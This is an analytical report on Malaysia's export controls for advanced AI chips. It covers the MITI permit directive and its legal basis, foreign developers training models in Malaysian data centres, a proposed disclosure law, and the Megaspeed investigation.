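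In July, news reports said that the US Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, to stop China from getting Nvidia's advanced chips through those countries. This was a bigger threat to Malaysia than a smuggling investigation, because a US licence requirement would affect every data centre in Johor that wanted Nvidia chips, including those that had done nothing wrong. MITI announced its own permit requirement within two weeks.

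In its 14 July press statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), MITI said it was closing "regulatory gaps" but did not mention the US draft. It also told companies to comply with applicable international obligations to avoid "secondary sanctions", which are penalties on third-country companies for dealing with a sanctioned party. Digital Watch's *Malaysia enforces trade controls on AI chips with US origin* linked the measure to growing US pressure over chips reaching China, and the timing strongly supports that link.

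Sixteen months passed before BIS named Malaysia in a chip licence rule, and the permit may have caused some of that delay. But BIS also had no settled policy after it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so it might have delayed anyway.

### Section 12 and the directive

The Strategic Trade Act treats listed and unlisted goods differently. Under section 7, the minister can put goods on the Strategic Items List by publishing an order in the government gazette. Section 9 forbids anyone to export, transship or bring in transit a listed item without a permit, regardless of what the exporter knows about the buyer.

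Section 12 of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) is the catch-all provision for unlisted goods. Anyone who "is informed by the relevant Authority or otherwise knows or has reason to believe" that an unlisted item will or may serve a "restricted activity" must notify the authority at least 30 days before exporting it. The authority decides whether to allow the export and can make it conditional on a permit.

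A restricted activity is any activity that supports the development, production, use, storage or spread of weapons of mass destruction, which the bill limits to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems. Doing business with people engaged in such activities also counts.

MITI applied section 12 to AI chips through MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), addressed to exporters, freight forwarders and other intermediaries. The Strategic Trade Controller is the official who runs the permit system. The directive identifies chips mainly by TPP, the US measure of computing power, and by performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip qualifies in any of these cases:

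- Its TPP is 4,800 or more, at any density. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second reaches this level.
- Its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6.
- Its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 3.75 and qualifies, while one of the same size with a TPP of 2,300 has a density just under 2.9 and does not. The directive also exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those for gaming computers. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the main category mirrors its US counterpart, so an exporter that knows a chip's US classification will usually know its Malaysian one.

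The directive also covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a qualifying chip, so putting a chip inside a server does not avoid the control. Further categories cover encryption products that reach the same thresholds. The press statement refers only to chips of US origin, but Baker McKenzie and Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) both point out that the directive has no such limit. A sufficiently powerful chip designed in China would therefore also qualify.

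An exporter applying for a permit must attach the manufacturer's product classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin. The licence requirement may be the most useful part of the measure for the United States. MITI says that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, yet it requires exporters of American chips to have US permission before it grants its own. BIS would probably have refused that permission for chips going to China, so a truthful application would also have failed in Malaysia.

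MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* gives the maximum penalties for intentionally breaking section 12 as ten years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both for an individual, and a fine of RM20 million for a company. These maximums are halved for offences committed without intent or knowledge. The 2010 bill had set the same figures as minimums, which would have left judges little choice in sentencing.

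A fine of RM20 million is roughly US$5 million, less than the price of 50 of the servers in Singapore's November 2026 charges. A company moving hundreds of servers could treat it as a business expense. Its directors would worry more about prison and about losing the goods, which the bill allows customs and police officers to seize.

### Which exporters have to notify MITI

The press statement describes the rule in two ways. Its first sentence requires a permit for "all exports, tranships and transits" of US high-performance AI chips. Its second describes section 12 as a duty on people who know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that an item will be misused or used for a restricted activity. The same day, Free Malaysia Today reported that people must notify the authorities if they planned to handle US AI chips, while The Star included the condition about knowledge or suspicion.

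The official texts compare as follows.

| Text | Who must give 30 days' notice | Who needs a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 12, in the 2010 bill | Anyone whom the authority informs, or who knows or has reason to believe, that the item will or may serve a restricted activity | Anyone whom the authority allows to export only with a permit |
| Press statement, July 2025 | Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects misuse or a restricted activity | Everyone shipping high-performance US AI chips |
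| Directive No. 1/2025 | Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects a restricted activity | Anyone shipping "such" chips, after the authority has decided whether to allow it |
| Industry guideline | Anyone whose product meets the technical specification, or who cannot tell whether it does | Anyone whom MITI tells to apply |

The statute and the directive support the narrower reading, that exporters must give notice only if they know of a weapons-related use or have reasonable grounds to suspect one. Paragraph 3 of the directive requires notice "if" the exporter has that knowledge or suspicion, a condition that would be pointless if every exporter had to notify. The law firm Rahmat Lim reached the same conclusion but left open whether MITI would demand notice anyway. Another firm, Donovan & Ho, also described the duty as conditional.

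MITI could point to paragraph 5 of the directive, which requires "any person" who intends to ship such chips to apply for a permit and does not mention suspicion. But the person applies only after the authority has decided whether to allow the shipment, and under section 12 the authority makes that decision in response to a notice. An exporter with no duty to give notice would therefore never reach the point of applying for a permit.

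MITI has a better argument in the words "informed by the relevant Authority". If the directive informed every exporter that AI chips may serve a restricted activity, it might have triggered section 12 for all of them at once. Its opening paragraph refers to chips "that may be used in a restricted activity", but that phrase comes almost word for word from the Act's definition of an unlisted item, so it applies to anything section 12 could cover. It is therefore weak evidence that the Controller meant to inform every exporter.

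MITI could have written a universal duty clearly, as it did for other goods a month later. In the *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025), the Controller "informs" traders that the scheduled items, isocyanates (a family of industrial chemicals) and equipment for producing them, may be used in a restricted activity. MITI withdrew that directive in May 2026. When MITI revised the AI chip directive in December 2025, it kept the conditional wording, although one more sentence would have brought the directive into line with the press statement.

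An earlier directive also points toward the narrower reading. In December 2024, MITI used section 12 to control ball bearings, with the same conditions about knowledge and suspicion, according to MITI's *Invitation to STA 2010 Client's Day and STA 2010 Clinic (Southern Region)*, a page that collects its notices on the Act. Ball bearings go into washing machines and car wheels. Without the conditions, a washing-machine exporter would have to give the government a month's notice of each shipment, which nobody would expect.

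MITI now asks for more than the directive requires. Under the guideline, an exporter whose product meets the specification must email an assessment form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before shipping. The form has no question about whether the exporter suspects anything. The secretariat then tells the exporter whether it needs a permit. So MITI seems to want notice in every case, which would answer Rahmat Lim's question. But the guideline contradicts the press statement, since some shipments could go ahead without a permit after the assessment.

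A careful company will fill in the form, because it would rather wait a month than risk prosecution. A smuggler will ignore the form, and a prosecutor would then have to persuade a court that the smuggler had broken section 12 itself. The Act lets the Controller issue guidelines on procedure, but a guideline probably cannot create a criminal duty that section 12 does not contain.

The lower penalties for acting "without knowledge" do not relieve prosecutors of proving that an exporter had reason to suspect its buyer, because an exporter with no such reason would not have broken the notice duty. In the 2010 bill, these penalties apply to someone who did not know that exporting without a permit was unlawful. They could apply, for example, to an exporter that suspected its buyer was building missiles but had never heard of section 12.

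Some AI servers may need a permit for a different reason. Several of the directive's categories describe products "specified in" the Strategic Items List that also exceed the AI thresholds. Products on that list are not unlisted items, and section 9 requires a permit for them with no suspicion test. Baker McKenzie advised exporters to check the list regardless of the directive. The press statement would be correct that a permit is required for a server that met one of the list's technical descriptions, perhaps because of its encryption functions, even though the statement cites the wrong section.

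### A weapons law and commercial buyers

The suspicion test matters because the usual Chinese buyer of AI chips is a technology company. Suppose a Malaysian reseller sells 100 servers to a company in Hangzhou that wants to train a shopping assistant. The company has no connection with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the reseller knows its business well enough not to suspect one. BIS would treat an unlicensed sale as a serious violation, but section 12 would not require the reseller to give notice of it.

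In the guideline, MITI describes the directive's purpose as controlling AI chips "with potential military or WMD applications". The Act is narrower, since a military use is a restricted activity only if it supports a weapon of mass destruction or its delivery system. BIS also wants to keep advanced AI out of Chinese military planning, cyber attacks and mass surveillance, which the Act does not restrict unless they meet that condition. An exporter could therefore know that its chips were going to a maker of software for conventional drones and still have no duty under section 12.

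Under the directive's test, the exporter must at least have reasonable grounds to suspect that a restricted use is intended or likely. The remote possibility that a model trained on advanced AI chips might one day help someone design a chemical weapon would not meet that test. Section 12 is less strict, and its words "will or may be used" leave MITI some room to argue that this possibility is enough because the chips are general-purpose machines. But the same reasoning would cover every powerful computer.

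The definition of restricted activity also covers any transaction with someone engaged in weapons-related work, even if the goods have another purpose. It could cover chips sold for the medical school of a Chinese university that has a laboratory working on nuclear-capable missiles, at least if the law treats the university as one person. Exporters would need to investigate their buyers to discover such connections. Most large commercial AI developers would still fall outside the definition, and Baker McKenzie questioned how closely MITI would examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI uses.

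The red flags in the guideline suggest that MITI is more worried about diversion than about weapons. They include new or unknown companies placing large orders, shell companies as buyers, goods sent to free-trade zones with unclear onward destinations, and an "unusually high number of chips for a data center without clear purpose". These are sensible signs that someone is moving chips to China. But they are weak evidence of a link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so an exporter could see all four and still not have the suspicion that section 12 requires.

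MITI could, however, use the weapons law immediately, and the law fitted Malaysia's position that it recognises only UN sanctions. In July 2026, Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the control as licensing for "unlisted strategic goods". It cited Security Council Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, and the security exceptions in trade law, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). Malaysia can therefore describe the permit to China as part of its UN obligations, while the United States gets a check on its chips. Singapore's fraud charges serve a similar diplomatic purpose.

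The same Act gives the minister better-suited powers that do not need a vote in parliament. If the minister put AI chips on the Strategic Items List, every export would need a permit, regardless of suspicion. The minister could also designate a company as a prohibited end user, which under the 2010 bill makes it an offence to send that company any item, listed or unlisted. Both steps would be harder to present to Beijing as routine, particularly a published list naming Chinese AI companies.

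### Chips that leave, pass through or stay

Suppose that in March 2026 a company in Malaysia sells 200 used AI servers to an online retailer in China and plans to ship them there. The shipment would be an export, and the servers exceed the thresholds. MITI's guideline calls for the assessment form, and the press statement calls for a permit. But as the directive is worded, the seller must give notice only if it suspects a weapons link.

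A seller who files the form has to name the end user, the final destination and any re-export authorisation from the country of origin. MITI would see that a required US licence was missing and could hold up the shipment. If the seller files nothing and describes the servers to customs as ordinary office computers, prosecutors have a much easier case. MITI has warned that giving customs false information about these goods is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967. Because that offence does not depend on who is buying the servers, the false declaration may be easier to punish than the export, as in Singapore.

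The directive covers both transshipment and transit, so it would apply to a container of AI servers that arrives by ship from Taiwan at Port Klang, Malaysia's largest port, and leaves for Shanghai on another ship. The guideline extends the directive to free-trade zones, where customs rules are often lighter. The 2010 bill defines transit broadly enough to include goods that never leave the ship, but it excludes foreign vessels that merely pass through Malaysian waters under international law, so a container ship sailing up the Strait of Malacca without stopping does not have to declare any chips on board.

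The notice duty works badly for this container. Someone would have to notify MITI weeks before the container left Taiwan. The freight forwarder in Malaysia may know only what is on the shipping documents, so it is less likely than an exporter to have grounds for suspicion, and prosecutors would have to prove what it suspected. A defence lawyer could also argue that section 12, as worded in the bill, requires notice of an intention "to export", and that the directive added transshipment and transit. Prosecutors could answer that the bill defines export as taking goods out of Malaysia or causing someone else to do so, which might include moving a container from one ship to another.

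Finally, a company that imported 2,000 AI chips, installed them in Johor and left them there would need no permit. MITI confirmed in November 2026 that importing AI chips did not require a permit or licence, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The directive does not apply because the chips stay in Malaysia. Renting them to a foreign company over a network would not change that, since the directive lists only hardware. If the owner later sold the chips abroad, it would be in the same position as the company near Kuala Lumpur.

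Leaving imports unlicensed makes sense for a country that wants data centres, but it makes exports harder to police. An official who finds 1,500 chips in a building in Johor cannot tell whether 500 are missing without knowing how many arrived. Ordinary import records may help, although customs codes do not sort servers by TPP. The AI chip directive requires officers to look up technical specifications, whereas the ball-bearing directive listed four customs codes that they could read on a form.

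On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked in parliament how the United States could expect Malaysia to enforce the new US rules without knowing who was importing the chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia had therefore asked the United States for a list of importers. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) also reported that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers. An import licence would have given Malaysia much of that information without American help.

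### Enforcement since July 2025

There are no public figures on how many AI chip permits companies have sought or MITI has granted or refused. MITI has not announced any seizures or prosecutions under the directive either. That could mean that exporters are complying, that few AI chips leave Malaysia openly, or that the authorities are not catching those who ignore the rule. Without even a count of applications, outsiders cannot tell which is true.

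On 3 December 2025, MITI began allowing companies with an approved internal compliance programme, a set of procedures for following the Act, to apply for permits covering several shipments. This is reasonable for companies that regularly export servers, but it gives MITI less to check each time. Holders of single-use permits must submit a statement verifying delivery within two months of the export, while holders of multiple-use or bulk permits keep the statement and produce it only when MITI asks. For these permits, the statement's value as a check on diversion therefore depends on how often MITI asks for it.

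The secretariat also invited companies in southern Malaysia, where many of the data centres are, to individual consultations in Johor Bahru on 20 October 2026. One stated aim was to avoid delays caused by "differing interpretations between companies and the authorities". This referred to permits under the Act in general, but much of the AI chip directive is also open to interpretation.

The stopgap permit requirement has kept the same legal basis for well over a year. MITI said in July 2025 that it was reviewing whether to put US AI chips on the Strategic Items List, but Malaysia's WTO notification a year later still described them as unlisted. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* dates the list's latest amendment to 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive. Donovan & Ho reported in 2025 that the government had consulted industry and proposed amending the Act in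 2026. MITI's notices up to October 2026 do not announce an amendment.

The permit's first public test began in November 2026, when Malaysia started checking whether anyone had illegally re-exported chips, including chips linked to the Singapore company Megaspeed. On 19 November, deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament that the authorities would review shipments under domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The trade ministry (MITI) and customs were still trying to establish whether chips brought into or through Malaysia had left legally, according to The Star's *Miti, Customs probing whether semiconductor chips were legally re-exported via Malaysia* (2026).

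The directive did not apply to chips that left before 14 July 2025, though the exporter could still have needed a permit if the chips were on the Strategic Items List, or could have lied to customs. For later shipments, investigators can check whether the exporter had a permit. If it had none, prosecutors would probably look first for a false customs declaration, because a charge under section 12 could force a court to decide whether an exporter that did not suspect a weapons link had to notify MITI.

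## Foreign companies renting Malaysian data centres to train AI models

Malaysia's permit requirement applies when AI chips leave the country. A Chinese company can rent servers in Malaysia, train a model on them and take the finished model home without moving any chips. Malaysian rules have not required data centres to disclose their end users. In November 2026 the trade minister proposed a disclosure law, but as he has described it, the government would learn how many chips a data centre has and not who rents them.

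### The engineers with the hard drives

The Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes the best-documented case. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers to train a model. By June they were back in China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

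The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once they were abroad. They carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet could have taken months. At 100 megabits a second, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days. But 500 gigabytes of results would take only about 11 hours at that speed, so the developer could have sent the model home over an ordinary connection, even if customs officers had searched every suitcase leaving Kuala Lumpur.

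The developer had turned to the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singapore subsidiary. Nvidia and its vendors then began to audit the end users of AI chips more strictly. Late that year, the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers, who had packed the drives together the year before, also split them among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

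By this account, the data centre knew that its customer was Chinese and helped make it look Malaysian. It is less clear whether anyone broke the law. The US headquarters test applied to sales of chips to Chinese-owned companies, and the developer had bought none. BIS published its warning about training models for Chinese companies in May 2025, two months after the engineers' flight. If the data centre gave a chip vendor false information about its customers, that might have been an offence, as Singapore's prosecutors allege in the Aperia case. Huang and Lin did not report what the data centre told its vendors, and they noted that layers of intermediaries make violations hard to see.

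MITI responded on 18 June 2025 that it was "verifying the matter with relevant agencies" to find out whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). It also said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions". But it called circumventing export controls illegal and offered to help other governments monitor trade in sensitive goods. *MITI Looking Into Reports Of Chinese AI Model Training In Malaysia* (Kamel, 2025) reports that MITI also gave companies the advice about secondary sanctions that it repeated in July.

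Most of this answer is about trade in goods, but the engineers had not traded any goods. MITI does not appear to have published the result of its checks. Less than a month later, it introduced the permit requirement, which would not have affected the engineers.

China's foreign ministry said of the case that Beijing requires Chinese companies to obey local law and opposes "any act of coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China". Malaysia could expect a complaint from Beijing if it barred Chinese customers from its data centres at Washington's request.

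### Alibaba, ByteDance and the size of the market

Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. The two people said such training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the US government moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The companies typically leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. The report does not separate training in Malaysia from training elsewhere in the region.

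Some training stayed in China. DeepSeek had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the US bans and was training its models there. Chinese companies are also not allowed to move private data out of the country, so a developer adapting a model to a Chinese client's private records has to do that work in China.

A data-centre operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that the arrangement was "all legally compliant". The newspaper agreed, because the Trump administration had scrapped the Diffusion Rule. That conclusion was too confident, given BIS's May 2025 warning. Still, the remark shows that at least some people in the business thought they had nothing to hide.

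The largest reported project in Malaysia became public in March 2026. ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems there, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips in total, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Reuters. The hardware would cost more than US$2.5 billion. ByteDance planned to use it for AI research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide.

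ByteDance could not have imported these chips into China, because even the Trump administration's relaxed export policy excluded them, as The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* noted. But Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reported that Nvidia had no objection to the Malaysian arrangement and considered it legal, and that BIS also accepted it, "at least for now". It is unclear how many of the chips Aolani had installed by November 2026, when BIS introduced a licence requirement for remote access.

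Industry participants estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or about 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Not all of this capacity is used to train models. Data centres in Malaysia also run social media and e-commerce services, and Chinese cloud companies use the region's data centres to serve customers outside China. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how much Malaysian data centres depend on Chinese business than of how much training they host, for which there is no public figure.

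The dependence may grow because Malaysia is still building data centres. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3 gigawatts of capacity under construction over a few years, and argued that only AI could use so much in one place. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity ahead of demand and reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the national total. This gives the government a reason not to question operators closely about their customers.

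### Who knows what about a training run

Several companies may be involved when a developer in Beijing uses a data centre in Johor. A landlord provides the building, electricity and cooling. A server operator installs the chips and rents out access to them, sometimes through a cloud reseller that buys computing time in bulk and sells it on. The New York Times, for example, reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre belonging to the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

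Each of them normally has different information.

| Company | What it normally knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Who its tenant is, how much space the tenant rents and how much electricity it uses | Which chips are in the servers and who uses them |
| Server operator | How many chips it has, which customers rent them and for how long | Who is behind a reseller or a front company, and what they are computing |
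| Cloud reseller | Who pays for the computing time | Who ultimately owns the customer, and what the customer is computing |
| Developer | The data, the model and the amount of computing power used | Whether the chips originally reached Malaysia lawfully |

One company can fill several of these roles. The data centre in the hard-drive case evidently dealt with the Chinese developer directly, so it knew more than an ordinary landlord would. Other cases involve more parties than the table shows. Huang and Lin described a fund that bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data centre after the fund's manager had found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, put US$5 million into the fund in January 2025 after hearing that "we should move fast before the rules tighten up". An investor like Ooi partly owns the servers but may never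 learn what they are used for.

A data centre's customers also change after the chips arrive. In early 2025 a Beijing-based technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. If the data centre had named the American company as its customer when it ordered the servers, that information would have been correct then but out of date within a few months. A check at the point of sale cannot catch such a change unless the buyer also has to report new customers.

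Teoh reported in November 2026 that Malaysia's regulations did not require data centres to reveal their end users. On 24 November, MITI still had no details from operators about their China-based customers, according to The Star's *Johari* (2026).

The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), the government's investment agency, apparently knows who at least some data-centre tenants are. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) reports that in late November MITI relied on MIDA's records when it said that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary was neither a data-centre operator nor a tenant in Malaysia. But a list of tenants might include a company like Speedmatrix without showing whose models its servers were training.

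US law mainly gives operators a reason to investigate where their chips came from. A foreign company violates that law if it knowingly buys chips that were exported without a required licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) therefore suggests that operators check everyone in the chain of custody and verify the licences, but these checks may reveal nothing about the operators' tenants.

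Malaysia had 55 operating data centres in November 2026, few enough for a ministry to ask each operator for a list of its customers, but it had not made a rule requiring operators to provide one. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* (2025) argued that data-centre growth had far outpaced the government's ability to regulate it. That may be true of electricity and water, which take engineers and inspectors to manage, but collecting customer lists takes much less.

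### Nvidia's conditions for its cloud partners

Nvidia collects some of the information that Malaysia does not. According to Teoh, it requires its cloud partners, which include YTL, to provide some details of who their customers are and to cap their Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer.

The 49% cap leaves plenty of room for training. If it applied to the number of chips, a partner with 10,000 could rent 4,900 of them to a single Chinese developer, about twice as many as the hard-drive developer used. But it is unclear whether "services" means chips, computing time or revenue, and a partner could be under 49% on one measure and over it on another.

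The ByteDance project is hard to reconcile with any of these measures. Aolani had about US$100 million worth of hardware before the project, which would add more than US$2.5 billion. If ByteDance rented all of the new chips, it would use about 96% of Aolani's hardware by value. Perhaps ByteDance meant to use only part of the cluster, Aolani planned to grow in other ways, or the cap did not apply to Aolani. Since Nvidia reportedly had no objection, the cap does not seem to have blocked the project.

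A customer's declared nationality also affects the count. The hard-drive developer's company in Kuala Lumpur had Malaysian directors and an offshore parent, so a partner could have reported it as Malaysian business. According to Huang and Lin, stricter audits by Nvidia and its vendors led the data centre to ask for a Malaysian company. The audits apparently changed the name on the contract but not the training. To do better, Nvidia would have to trace the offshore parent's owners, and it might lose a sale if it found them.

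Nvidia has a strong means of enforcing its conditions, because it can stop supplying partners that break them. But it makes its money by selling chips, answers to US regulators, and has no duty to pass customer information to MITI.

### The proposed disclosure law

On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data-centre operations, including their use of high-performance chips. Companies applying to build data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they were bringing into the country, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Johari said the information would help the government monitor how companies used the chips.

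Operators would also have to disclose their electricity consumption, according to a Malay Mail report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. This would be compared with the number of chips they declare. If an operator declared 10,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 6,000, the other 4,000 may have left the country. The government also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use.

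Tom's Hardware saw the variation in chips' power draw and the lack of physical audits of the data centres as weaknesses in this check. A low reading could mean that chips are missing, or that they are idle because no customer is renting them. Johari created another problem on 24 November, when he said that data centres would not have to declare GPUs outside US export controls. Because those GPUs also use electricity, an operator that had shipped its best chips to China could fill the racks with exempt ones and keep its electricity bill about the same.

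The exemption also seems inconsistent with Malaysia's refusal to recognise unilateral controls, since what operators have to report to the Malaysian government would depend on a US list. It makes sense if the main purpose is to reassure Washington. But if Malaysia wanted to know who was training AI models on its territory, it would also need to count powerful chips from China.

The rules were still at the planning stage on 24 November, and the government has not published a draft and may not do so soon. In October the Ministry of Economy said that a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill would go to the cabinet in 2027, mainly to deal with energy and water, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026). It is unclear whether Johari's disclosure rules would be part of that bill or a separate law.

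### What the law would have shown in March 2025

If the proposed law had been in force when the four engineers landed, its duty on companies planning to build might not have applied to the data centre, which was already operating. If it had applied, the government would have had the operator's name, the address and the total number of controlled chips on the site.

The government would not have known who was training a model, because the proposal as reported does not call for a list of customers. Even a list might have named only the company in Kuala Lumpur, whose three Malaysian directors and offshore parent were already listed in the corporate registry. To find the Chinese developer, the government would have had to require the data centre's operator to identify its customers' ultimate owners. In this case the operator could have done so, because it had dealt with the developer before the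 Malaysian company existed.

The government also would not have learned how much computing power the developer used, which depends on the number of chips and how long they ran. About 2,400 chips running continuously come to 1.7 million chip-hours over 30 days and 5.2 million over 90 days. A count of every chip in the building sets an upper limit but does not show that one customer had 300 of the servers, or for how long. The electricity figures would have helped a little, since the developer's servers would have added about 3 megawatts to the load if each drew 10 kilowatts. But those figures would not have identified the customer, because the servers would have drawn much the same power for a Malaysian bank as for a developer from Beijing.

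Operators that rent out servers already keep better records because they have to bill customers for their use. A law could require them to report the identity and ultimate owner of any customer that used more than, say, a million chip-hours in three months. The hard-drive developer would have passed that threshold in less than three weeks of continuous use. American cloud companies with data centres in Malaysia would probably object to giving a foreign government customer information, though a high threshold would keep most customers out of the reports.

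The hardest thing to discover would have been what the engineers were training. The operator could run the servers without looking at the data, which arrived in suitcases, or the results, which left as files. The government could require customers to declare the purpose of large jobs. Some would lie, but a false declaration would give Malaysian prosecutors the kind of evidence that Singaporean prosecutors have used in the Aperia case.

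Johari has described a narrower aim of ensuring that companies import restricted chips for domestic use and do not re-export them. The chips in the hard-drive case would have passed that test because they never left Malaysia. He took the same approach to Speedmatrix, saying he could not see what law the government would use to investigate if it had bought GPUs for its own use in data centres.

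## The Megaspeed investigation in Singapore and Malaysia

Megaspeed International is a cloud-computing company incorporated in Singapore. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, runs servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. US officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 for possible export-control violations, and Singapore's police have been investigating it since February 2025 for possible false declarations. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that the country had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix. Three days later, his ministry was checking with customs whether the company's chips had left the country. None of the three governments has announced charges against either company, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

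### The company and the allegations

Megaspeed reportedly bought high-end Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centres and brings in its own servers and chips, according to a MITI statement reported in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026). Speedmatrix should therefore know who its customers are, though the data centre operators may not.

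One allegation is that restricted chips went to China through Speedmatrix. *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (Chuah, 2026) reports that the company received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025. A company equipping data centres might well receive that many. Nobody has published how many chips the shipments contained, or how many shipments the company sent out of Malaysia in that period.

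*Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) notes a different allegation by The New York Times, that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. Both allegations could be true if they concern different servers. But chips running Alibaba's software in Johor were not in China, so proof of the Alibaba arrangement would weaken the smuggling case for those chips.

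It is also unclear whether serving Alibaba from Johor would have broken US law. That could depend on what Megaspeed told its suppliers, what Alibaba used the chips for and who ultimately owned Megaspeed. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described Alice Huang as one of Megaspeed's "key controllers" but did not say who owned the company. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, the US headquarters test would have required a licence for the chips Megaspeed bought, whoever its customers were.

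Megaspeed issued its denial on 23 December 2025, in response to a Bloomberg report. It said that BIS, MITI and Nvidia, among others, had conducted "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit chip transfers. Finding every chip in place would be good evidence against smuggling, though not against the Alibaba allegation. But this is Megaspeed's own account, and MITI later rejected any suggestion that its visits had cleared the company. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed eleven months after the denial.

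### Singapore's inquiry

In February 2025, Singapore police and customs officers began investigating several companies and their key officers, including Megaspeed and its controllers. They suspected that buyers had made false declarations when purchasing servers, the same kind of suspicion that led to Singapore's separate fraud prosecutions. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, was Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson at the time. Police did not investigate her for espionage.

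The US Department of Commerce had opened its investigation earlier, in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement (US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Singapore says it learnt of the US interest only on 24 June 2025, when BIS carried out a check at Megaspeed.

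For about four months, Singapore was investigating Megaspeed without knowing that the United States was too. US officials had an obvious opportunity to mention it in March 2025, when Shanmugam said Singapore had asked them for information about the servers in its fraud case. They may have wanted to keep their investigation secret from anyone who might warn the company. But if so, the secrecy also kept Singapore's police from concentrating on a company Washington already suspected.

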